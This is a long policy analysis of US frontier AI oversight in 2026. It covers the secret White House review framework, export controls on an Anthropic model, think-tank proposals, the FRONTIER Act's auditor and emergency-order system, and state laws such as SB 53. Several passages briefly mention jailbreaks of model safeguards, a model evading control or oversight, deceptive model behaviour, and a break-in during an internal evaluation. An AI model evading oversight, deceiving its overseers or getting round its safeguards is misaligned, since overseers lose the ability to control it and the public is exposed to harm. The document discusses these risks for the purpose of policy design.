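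The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. They later previewed it to selected technology companies. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the previews had mostly left out smaller companies and open-source developers, and the coalition argued that this favoured the largest labs. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had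 access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no sign that it has been published since.

Trump's public approach did change. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the agreement created no new legal requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a turn away from the June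 review. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

No reporting on the accord indicates that it withdraws the June order or limits the Commerce Department's export powers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at CAISI, the government's AI testing center, which the administration has renamed again, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

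### CAP's case that the review is a license

Conner published the de facto licensing article on 6 August, five days after the deadline for the framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, had already called the June order an involuntary licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on 26 June, the day of OpenAI's limited preview. Three days later, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee published a post titled *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Conner welcomed the agreement on this description among experts across the political spectrum.

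Conner's first argument is a legal one, that Congress has never explicitly authorized the president to license AI models, yet the administration now sets the standards a frontier model must meet and decides who may use it early and when the public may have it. The argument is persuasive about the system as a whole but less so about the 12 June directive alone, because Congress has given the Commerce Department power over exports, and Anthropic called the directive legal even though it disputed the reasons for it.

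Conner also calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of the executive order signed ten days earlier, but it contradicts the order only in spirit. The order's disclaimer covers only what its section on frontier models authorizes, and it leaves export law unchanged. The administration could therefore force a model off the market without breaking the letter of its promise. This is worse for developers than a plain contradiction, because a court could not find that the administration had broken its promise.

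Only a small circle of people has read the framework, so the public cannot tell whether the administration applies it evenly, or at all. The government has a good reason to keep the exact hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help developers train for them and might help attackers. But it could keep the tests classified and still publish the rules on which models the review covers, how long it lasts, who counts as a trusted partner and how a company can appeal.

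Conner then argues that a voluntary program stops being voluntary when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. Anthropic had been in a legal and political fight with the Defense Department since February, when it tried to negotiate terms for the military's use of its models on classified systems. The administration went to court to defend its designation of the company as a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, and Conner is certain that OpenAI also took note of the export controls before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

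The evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is circumstantial. Anthropic had not refused a safety review in June. It says it spent the weeks before Fable's launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, and the framework it might have refused to join did not yet exist. The government would have sent the same letter whether it was alarmed about a jailbreak or held a grudge from the Pentagon dispute. But Conner's conclusion can hold without punishment as the motive. OpenAI needed to know only that the government could take a model away from every customer within hours and without giving reasons, which would make a prudent company agree to a "request".

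The informal licensing system may still exist even though Trump has told AI firms to police themselves. Unlike a formal license, which ends when the government repeals it, the system depends on what companies expect the government to do. The accord may have lowered those expectations, but as long as the administration can repeal the June directive, a developer with a powerful new model has reason to ask the government before releasing it.

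### One party with early access

For example, Conner says the administration could secretly decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not.

If a developer finished a much better model in mid-October of an election year, the government could ask for a limited release first, as it did with GPT-5.6. Republican staff could then use the new model to write and test advertisements, sort voters and plan spending, while Democratic staff had only older ones. About 12 days passed between the GPT-5.6 preview and the reported approval of its broad launch. A gap that long, starting in mid-October, would take up most of the time left before the vote.

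The example depends on whether the government can choose the partners and how large the advantage would be, and nobody outside the process knows either. OpenAI told officials who its partners were, but that does not mean officials could add or remove names. The advantage might be limited, because the losing side would still have every model already on the market. Conner does not allege that this happened, only that it could.

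In a second example, closer to how the government regulates other industries, a president could hold back one company's model while a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested, releases its own. Conner also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model may say as a condition of release, and notes that Trump has already signed an order against "woke AI".

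### The limits CAP proposes

Conner would accept a temporary presidential power to restrict a model's release if it came with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These limits would apply whichever law the president relied on, so an administration could not avoid them by using export controls. They would also cover restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The power would be weaker over those models because a government can stop new downloads but cannot recall copies people already have.

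Of these limits, disclosure would help most against favouring one party's committee, since the other party could immediately make a scandal of it. A court would probably be too slow to undo a 12-day head start, and the Democratic committee might struggle to show that it had any legal right to a model that a private company had not yet released. A company whose model the government has blocked is better placed to sue, because it loses sales every day and can point to a specific decision.

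Informal requests are harder to regulate than formal orders. OpenAI agreed to a government request about GPT-5.6, so there may have been no order for anyone to disclose or for a judge to review. A law that covered only formal restrictions would push officials towards informal ones. Conner asks for guardrails on "any attempts to restrict an AI model", which is broad enough to include requests, but Congress would have to define the guardrails. One simple rule would require officials to publish every request to delay or limit a release within a few days of making it.

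The congressional override is weaker than it sounds because, since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress cannot cancel an executive action by its own vote. It has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overturning a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019, Trump vetoed a resolution of this kind that would have ended the emergency declared to pay for a border wall. Congress could avoid this problem by making every restriction expire after a set period unless it votes to extend it. To keep a model restricted, the president would then have to persuade lawmakers that the danger was real.

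Conner wanted hearings on the Anthropic controls and the GPT-5.6 rollout right after the August recess or, failing that, at the top of the next Congress's agenda. Democratic majorities can hold them from January. Legislation is harder because Trump would have to sign a bill restricting a power his administration now uses without limits.

### Third Way's reading of the same events

Two weeks after Conner's article, Sexton described the June events in similar terms for Third Way. Sexton says a standing government veto over model releases "is already the status quo" and that the White House makes the final decision through executive orders and export controls. Both writers want Congress to replace this arrangement with a statute, but they disagree about the arrangement's main problem.

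Conner sees the main danger in the power itself, which a president might use to help friends and hurt enemies. Sexton is more concerned with the quality of the decisions. The directive against Fable 5 followed a report from one company to officials who were new to the matter, with no systematic evaluation or finding that Fable was riskier than other models. Sexton expects decisions like this to slow innovation, because developers cannot plan around them, and to weaken trust in any model the government clears. They could also make the public less safe if a more dangerous model gets through because its developer is on better terms with the White House.

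The charge of unequal treatment rests on a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sexton argues that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 and asks whether a similar phone call about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have led to a similar order. He cites a blog post comparing the two models on coding, which is weak evidence about hacking. Anthropic has better evidence, though it also had an interest in the result. It reviewed the report that it believes prompted the directive and found that GPT-5.5 could do the same things without a jailbreak. Even if that is right, the government may have had reason to worry, because Fable's safeguards exist to hold back abilities that a weaker model may not have, and a minor jailbreak could have been a sign that a more serious one would follow.

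Sexton also complains that the administration never explained why it lifted the controls or what had made the model safe. The reported security commitments are at least part of an answer, but they were negotiated privately, so another developer could not learn from them how to avoid the same controls.

Third Way proposes testing every frontier model before release under a single set of rules, so that the White House would have less room to improvise. CAP would let the president keep making the emergency decision but require the president to defend it in public and in court. The two proposals could be combined, since even a well-tested model may turn out to be dangerous after release. Sexton admits that the White House could still interfere with a review run by a government agency, and the AP's November report on CAISI suggests that this is already a problem.

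### Whether the June action was legitimate

Conner concedes in the Center for American Progress article that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. CAP had already written that the government might need to act against a model that threatened national security, so it could hardly argue that the government should not have that power.

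Some facts support the concession. Mythos could hack well enough to prompt a new executive order, and the controls were brief and ended with Anthropic adding safeguards. But Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws. The reported jailbreak was also in Fable 5, the public model, while Conner's concession names only Mythos. If Anthropic's description is right, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over a weakness that rival models also had.

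Outsiders cannot settle this, because the government has not published its evidence and Anthropic is an interested party. Conner argues that the secrecy and Trump's record of retaliation leave little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. That is a sound reason to demand the evidence, but it does not show that the decision was wrong. If the administration had waited for a statute in June and someone had then used the model to do serious damage, it would have faced criticism for waiting.

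CAP's own record is open to a similar challenge. In 2024 it looked for ways to use existing laws to regulate AI without waiting for Congress, and in 2026 it objected that Trump had acted without explicit authority from Congress. Governing for Impact and CAP suggested that foreign chips might be enough to bring an American model under IEEPA's emergency powers, even if its developer deployed it only at home. That was at least as much of a stretch as the June directive, because export controls apply to technology that foreigners are using. The chapter did not discuss how a president might use such powers against a political enemy.

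The Center for American Progress (CAP) can fairly reply that in August 2023, while asking Biden for an executive order, it wrote that direct government regulation would eventually be needed. Its letter to the White House a month earlier had pointed to a bill that gave Congress and the courts a quick role. The 2024 report set out to list existing powers, and such a list cannot add new checks. The report did ask for written criteria and published legal reasoning, neither of which the administration provided in June 2026.

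CAP's proposed limits have still become stricter. In 2024 the executive branch would mostly have checked itself, for example through an opinion from the president's own lawyers, and CAP wanted emergency plans shared only "where possible". By 2026 CAP's proposals made disclosure mandatory and guaranteed the courts a role. Conner attributes the change largely to Trump's conduct but extends the rule to "any president". Support for that rule will be tested when a Democratic president wants to restrict a model quickly and the limits get in the way.

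## Mandatory review before a model is released

In August 2026, Third Way proposed a mandatory review that a model would have to pass before reaching the public. Sexton names cars, medicines and nuclear technology as precedents, but the government regulates cars and medicines differently. A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine. A carmaker certifies its own cars against federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some of them later and can force a recall. Third Way's proposal is close to the system for medicines. The two House proposals that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote together, the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act, are closer to the system for cars.

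### Which models a review would cover

In the May memo on frontier models, Sexton accepts training compute as a workable way to identify the frontier but wants lawmakers to treat any threshold as provisional, mainly because so many large models are expected. Besides the 239 models that may have passed 10^26 operations by 2030, Sexton cites a projection of 357 above the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25.

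Those numbers matter a great deal if somebody has to test every model, though hardly at all if developers only have to publish a document. Only a handful of models had passed 10^26 by June 2025, so the projection implies about 50 new ones a year on average. Third Way wants CAISI to get at least $100 million a year. If CAISI spent all of that on these tests, it would have about $2 million per model, compared with about $300,000 on its current $15 million. Many of the models would also trail the best ones by then, so much of the testing would go to systems no more capable than those already on the market.

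The EU's AI Office can already move the threshold and add a model that falls below it if the model's abilities make it risky. Sexton wants federal officials to have both powers. The California and New York laws give officials no explicit power of that kind.

If the law defined frontier models by capability alone, officials would have to test a model to learn whether the law required them to test it. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins. The August memo therefore defines frontier models by both compute and capability. Most covered models would qualify automatically based on compute, and officials could add a smaller one if, for example, they discovered it was capable of hacking.

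Third Way wants Congress, not the states, to assign this power. Sexton argues that only a federal standard can be both uniform and up to date, because companies release models across state and national borders. Sexton adds that federal officials can draw on CAISI and similar institutes abroad. The argument is stronger on uniformity than on staying up to date, since a federal standard can go out of date as easily as a state one. The main House bill contains an example of how this can happen.

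That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any the developer uses for later fine-tuning. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review this threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms, even though those are usually a reason to lower the threshold. A small model that proved good at designing pathogens would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

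The timing of a review also matters. Third Way's proposal applies to companies that want to release a model. But the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July began during an internal evaluation, with a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A review at launch would have come too late to prevent it. Sexton wants safety evaluations throughout development but does not say who could stop the work if one went badly.

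Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, might not have applied to the break-in either. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown only of systems that a company offers to others, and only after incidents outside structured testing. The FRONTIER Act does cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Third Way's criteria and its two routes

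Sexton lists eight criteria for a review and thinks any system meeting them would improve on the present one. Review should be mandatory for every company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States. It should be comprehensive, with someone independent judging before launch whether the model is safe to release. It should be continuous, with checks during development and after release, and tiered, so that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model first. Decisions to block or clear a model should be flexible, expiring after a set time and remaining reversible as far as possible.

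Evaluations should also be as transparent as practicable. Review should not be so burdensome that it deters responsible competitors. Sexton calls this condition pro-competitive, and it partly addresses Third Way's own 2025 objection to licensing. Reviewers should consult the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, since classified information may bear on whether a model is safe.

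Some of these criteria conflict. Reviewers who rely on classified evidence can't publish it. Early access gives trusted defenders time to patch their systems, but it also lets whoever picks the defenders hand out favours, which is what worried Conner about the June system. A company can reverse the release of a model it runs on its own servers, but not of an open-weight model once people have copies, so a careful reviewer would have to be stricter with open-weight models from the start. Sexton does not discuss that case.

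Under the first route, CAISI would both test models and decide on their release. Sexton likes the simplicity of this, since everyone understands what a government regulator does. CAISI also sits in the Commerce Department alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls on related technologies such as advanced chips, and a government agency can get classified information more easily than a private firm can.

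Sexton admits two drawbacks. First, companies ship frontier models every few months, while agencies like the FDA can take years to act. The memo's example is a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years before the FDA approved it in June 2026. Second, letting the executive branch decide on releases invites interference from the White House.

CAISI could not do this job with its current resources. Sexton wants Congress to authorize it in law and raise its budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year, a figure that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also supports. The FRONTIER Act puts a company in its top tier only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, which is more than 200 times CAISI's current budget and 33 times the proposed one. A tester doesn't need to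 match a developer's spending, but it needs to hire people whom developers would pay very well.

The second route would use independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the government would license but AI companies would hire and pay. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea, argues that statutory rules become outdated because the technology is hard to measure and changes quickly. Competing IVOs could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Policy Gradients, a publication of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, adds that specialists in the industry have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department.

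Sexton finds much of this attractive and thinks a third party could shield decisions from the White House. But an auditor that depends on fees from AI companies could become a rubber stamp, and private firms would have more difficulty getting classified information. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

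Sexton does not choose between the routes but wants CAISI to get the money either way, because CAISI would have to write the safety procedures that private auditors apply.

### What the two House proposals would do

The first proposal, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license the IVOs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an IVO to check whether the company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies this would cover.

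The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also collect fees from IVOs and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The draft's summary lists no government power to stop a model. An IVO that found a violation could refer it to the US attorney general, or to state attorneys general who had signed up for referrals, and they could go to court.

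Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors broke up the 269-page draft because, as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The sponsors also changed who would run the system. The July text never mentions CAISI, and the new Under Secretary would license the IVOs instead. The text authorizes no money for the regulator, apart from a fee to cover the cost of registering developers.

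Under the July bill, anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on it by the day of release and notify the government of serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months would also have to publish and follow a safety plan, register with the government and pay for an outside audit every year. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over that period would have to hire an IVO. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts that group at roughly five companies.

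An IVO would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore carry more risk than a less useful one and still pass. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

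The July bill also contains a power to stop a model, which works in steps:

1. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds that the danger leaves no time for this. The order lasts 45 days at most.
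3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, has to show the company the evidence, and bears the burden of proof.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
5. Every order must state what would end it. The company can apply to have it lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

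Sexton objects that neither proposal requires an IVO or the government to consider, before a model is released, whether to block it. The July text supports this objection. It leaves the release decision to the company, which must explain in its safety plan how it reviews test results to make that decision. The IVO assesses the company's precautions on a schedule that need not match any release. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, including before every major release, but could also let every model be released without demanding one.

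The objection is overstated only if it implies that the government would have no power before a launch, because the Secretary can stop a model during development. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

The government would also rely on people inside the companies to report what the auditors miss. The June draft protected whistleblowers from retaliation, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the July bill gives them no channel for reporting violations of the new system.

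Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Besides changing its treatment of state laws, the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from early December. Sexton's objection therefore probably still applies, though it is unclear without the full text how much of the July procedure remains.

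### One model under three systems

Suppose an American company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years, and has just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its testers find that the model can break into the control systems of water utilities, and that a determined user gets past its safeguards in about one attempt in fifty. The company wants to release the model in two weeks.

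Under current practice, the company can show the model to CAISI and, through the June executive order, to officials who run classified hacking tests. Those officials would probably label it a covered frontier model and could have up to 30 days with it before the company gives it to outside partners. The order doesn't let them refuse a release, so the company could launch on schedule, but it probably wouldn't because the Commerce Department could respond with export controls, as it did to Anthropic. The outcome would depend on a private negotiation with no published standard.

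Under Third Way's CAISI route, the company would have to submit the model to CAISI, which would test it, consult the intelligence agencies and decide whether it was safe to release. With one attempt in fifty succeeding, CAISI would presumably block the release. Water utilities and security firms could still get the model early to find and patch the flaws. Once the company had improved the safeguards, CAISI would test again and could lift the block. Sexton does not say how often safeguards may fail before a model counts as unsafe, how long CAISI may take, or who would hear an appeal. Congress would have to decide all three. The first is the hardest, because no safeguard works every time and one successful attempt might be enough to poison a town's water.

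Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would make the first decision itself. A launch would be legal if the company's safety plan allowed the release of such a model. If the plan ruled it out, launching would break the law and could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. If the IVO concluded that its last favourable report no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the company. The company would then have seven days to say what it would do, and the IVO would have seven more to judge the answer. The company could launch during this process unless the Secretary stepped in.

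The Secretary could act only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That finding would be possible for a model that could help attack a water system, since such an attack could plausibly injure more than 50 people. It would be harder to justify for a model that helped criminals lock the files of small businesses one at a time, because no single incident would come near the bill's thresholds, even if the total damage ran to billions. Third Way's broader test, whether a model is safe to release, could cover that model, although Sexton's own concern is also catastrophic harm.

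If the Secretary issued a provisional order, the company could ask for a hearing on day ten and get an answer by day 40. The order would lapse on day 45, leaving five days to issue a final one. A court could hear only constitutional challenges before the final order, so any other challenge to a provisional order that lapsed would never reach a judge. An episode as long as the export controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, could end before any court reviewed it.

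| | Current practice | Third Way's CAISI route | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company submit the model before release? | No | Yes | No, though the IVO has access to its systems and records |
| Who evaluates it? | CAISI and security agencies, if the company agrees | CAISI, with advice from security agencies | The company and its IVO |
| Who can block it? | The Commerce Department, through export controls | CAISI | The Secretary of Commerce |
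| On what ground? | No published standard | The model is not safe to release | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long does a first block last? | No set limit | A limited time, length not given | Up to 45 days |
| How can the company reverse it? | By negotiation | By passing a new evaluation | By application or hearing, then in court after a final order |

### CAP, PPI and Roosevelt

CAP supports part of this, but Conner's call for requirements on frontier models does not specify what the requirements should be. Congress could meet it by requiring a published safety plan, an outside audit or a test that every model must pass, and it could assign the testing to CAISI, another agency or private firms. The government approval that CAP sought in 2023 was for high-risk uses of AI, so it does not show what review CAP wants for frontier models.

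The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders partly meet the limits CAP would place on a presidential power to restrict models. The Secretary must send each order to congressional committees within three days, publish final orders with reasons, and defend them in court. But the Secretary need not publish provisional orders, and the Act gives Congress no vote to overturn an order.

The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used any other method. An administration might still claim a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government. If it sent a letter as vague as the one Anthropic received in June, a court would first have to determine whether the restriction was based on imminent catastrophic risk or something else.

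PPI's main paper on AI law, Fung's brief, came out a year before the first of the two proposals. Roosevelt's essay on public shareholding appeared the day after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, but it covers a different policy tool, votes inside the company. Neither is evidence of a position on pre-release testing.

### Delay, politics and auditors' pay

The usual objection to mandatory review is that it would be slow. Sexton concedes the risk, and Third Way's criteria address it. Reviewers would follow a model through development, leaving less to do at the end, and any block would expire rather than continue by default. Sexton's complaint that the present system is unpredictable is a second reply, though the evidence for it is limited. The two interruptions of June 2026 were shorter than a routine 30-day review would be. Companies might prefer a predictable month's delay to an unpredictable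 two weeks, but the memo gives no evidence that they do.

Third Way's plan doesn't set a deadline, but a bill by Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler does. According to MeriTalk, their American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, which could be extended by another 30. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before launching. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

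This deadline puts a firm limit on delay, but an agency with too few testers would clear models it had never properly examined. An administration that wanted to help a friendly company could simply let the time run out. Such a deadline is safe only if the reviewer is well funded, which strengthens Third Way's case for a larger CAISI budget.

The second objection is that officials would use the power for political ends. Sexton raises it against the CAISI route and hopes that IVOs would reduce the risk. He notes, however, that under the FRONTIER Act the decision would still belong to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet. The bill's details support this worry, since the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult that official but not get their agreement. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, notes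 that the office's only basis is one line in the bill's definitions.

Private auditors would therefore take over the testing from political officials, but the Secretary would still decide whether to act. A Secretary could ignore an IVO's warning about one company and act against another without any warning. The bill would make an ignored warning harder to hide, because state attorneys general who sign up would also receive the IVO's referrals. A company targeted without a warning could contest the action at the hearing and eventually in court. Third Way's other protections, common rules for all developers and evaluations that are as public as possible, would make favouritism easier to spot but wouldn't prevent it.

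The last objection concerns who pays the auditors. Sexton says only that IVOs could become rubber stamps "if designed poorly" and doesn't propose a design, but the bill would require the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to license only organizations that are independent of the AI industry. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified were found to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company failed to carry out. That exception is sensible because it gives auditors a reason to report problems.

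An IVO would still face considerable pressure to please its clients. About five companies would have to hire one, so losing a single client could mean losing a fifth of the market. The bill forbids companies from tying payment to the result of the simpler yearly audit, but for IVOs it leaves such matters to the Under Secretary's rules. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that went easy on a client would therefore mainly risk its licence, and the official who could revoke it works for the Secretary. Congress could deal with much of this by having the companies pay into a fund and letting the regulator choose the auditors. The June draft already had half of that arrangement, because it let CAISI collect fees from large developers.

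## State AI laws and whether Congress should override them

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, and more states may follow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. CAP wants states to stay free to go further than Congress. PPI asked Congress in 2025 to stop them for three years, and Third Way wants a single national standard to replace state rules on developers. We found no Roosevelt Institute position on this question.

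### What the three laws require

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have created new liability for harms caused by AI and required developers to build in a way to shut a model down and cloud computing companies to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then commissioned an expert report. The next bill, SB 53, asked mainly for disclosure. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter and more flexible law. Singer had been a lead writer of the expert report.

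Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish a plan for testing its models, preventing catastrophic harm and securing its systems. The company chooses its methods, but it must follow the published plan and explain any change within 30 days. The plan has to cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The company must also publish a report on each new model with the results of its risk assessments. Employees who work on these risks get an anonymous reporting channel and protection from retaliation. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

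Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains that SB 53 also makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that an incident counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model's deceptive behaviour materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. If a federal rule sets a similar standard, the office can let companies comply with California's rule by meeting the federal one.

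The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), and carried fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final law is much closer to SB 53 and caps fines for repeat violations at $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists three remaining differences: New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, requires the largest developers to keep the state informed about their ownership, and lets a state agency write further rules.

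Illinois also chose 72 hours and a $3 million maximum, and added the outside audits that California had dropped from its own bill.

None of the three sets a level of safety that a model must reach. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a legal analysis of the June draft, Bullock (2026) observes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones, general plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock thinks a federal override would do more harm by blocking the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than by displacing existing ones.

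The institutes have said little about the laws themselves.

| Law | CAP | Roosevelt | Third Way | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Praise for California's accountability laws in general, without naming it | None found | Describes its duties and notes that officials cannot add a smaller but dangerous model | None found; its brief came out before the law |
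| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | None found | None found | Same comment as on SB 53 | None found; its brief came out before the law |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Third Way is the only one of the four think tanks that has described what the state frontier AI laws require. CAP and PPI have argued about state AI law in general, most of which concerns uses such as hiring, health care and elections.

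### PPI's case for a pause

Fung's brief appeared on 24 June 2025, while the Senate was considering the House's ten-year moratorium. House Republicans had put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Fung objected to its length and to the use of reconciliation, which is meant for budget matters. PPI wanted a three-year moratorium passed by regular order, which would have needed some Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

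The case for overriding state AI laws starts with the more than 700 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. By the spring of 2025, 26 states had passed laws on uses of AI. Fung's main example is a California law on watermarks, the invisible marks that identify AI-generated content. Critics call watermarking expensive, error-prone and easy to get around, and the law exempts some AI systems, which puts the leading companies at a disadvantage. Fung adds that only Congress can properly settle questions such as who is liable for what an AI system does.

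Fung uses data privacy as an example of where this leads. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and 20 states had one by 2025. The laws differ on when a company needs consent to use sensitive data, how people opt out, and whether they can sue the company. A company therefore can't follow the strictest law everywhere and has to track them all.

Fung puts the cost of this at more than $1 trillion over ten years, including over $200 billion for small businesses. The figure comes from a January 2022 report by Daniel Castro, Luke Dascoli and Gillian Diebold for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank outside the four. Fung notes that the figure assumes all 50 states pass comprehensive privacy laws, but does not explain how the three calculated it.

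The privacy estimate is weak evidence about AI laws. Privacy laws apply to many ordinary businesses that keep customer records, whereas Brookings expects SB 53 to cover about five to eight companies, each with more than $500 million in revenue. The estimate also includes the cost of laws that states had not yet passed, since 30 states had no comprehensive privacy law when Fung was writing. A newer estimate also depends on an assumption about the future. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group's economist expects because he assumes that companies would adopt AI faster.

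Fung's argument about the strictest law does not apply well to frontier models either. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary 15-day deadline. Brookings expects companies to keep one set of safety practices for the whole country, and Fortune (2026) published a similar argument that the leading states are beginning to set national standards.

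The argument is stronger for laws on use, because these can contradict each other, and a company can't resolve a contradiction by following the stricter rule. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that the trade group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave an example at a debate on 1 December: some states require websites to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information they may keep to do it. Schruers was also concerned that such conflicts would hurt small businesses most.

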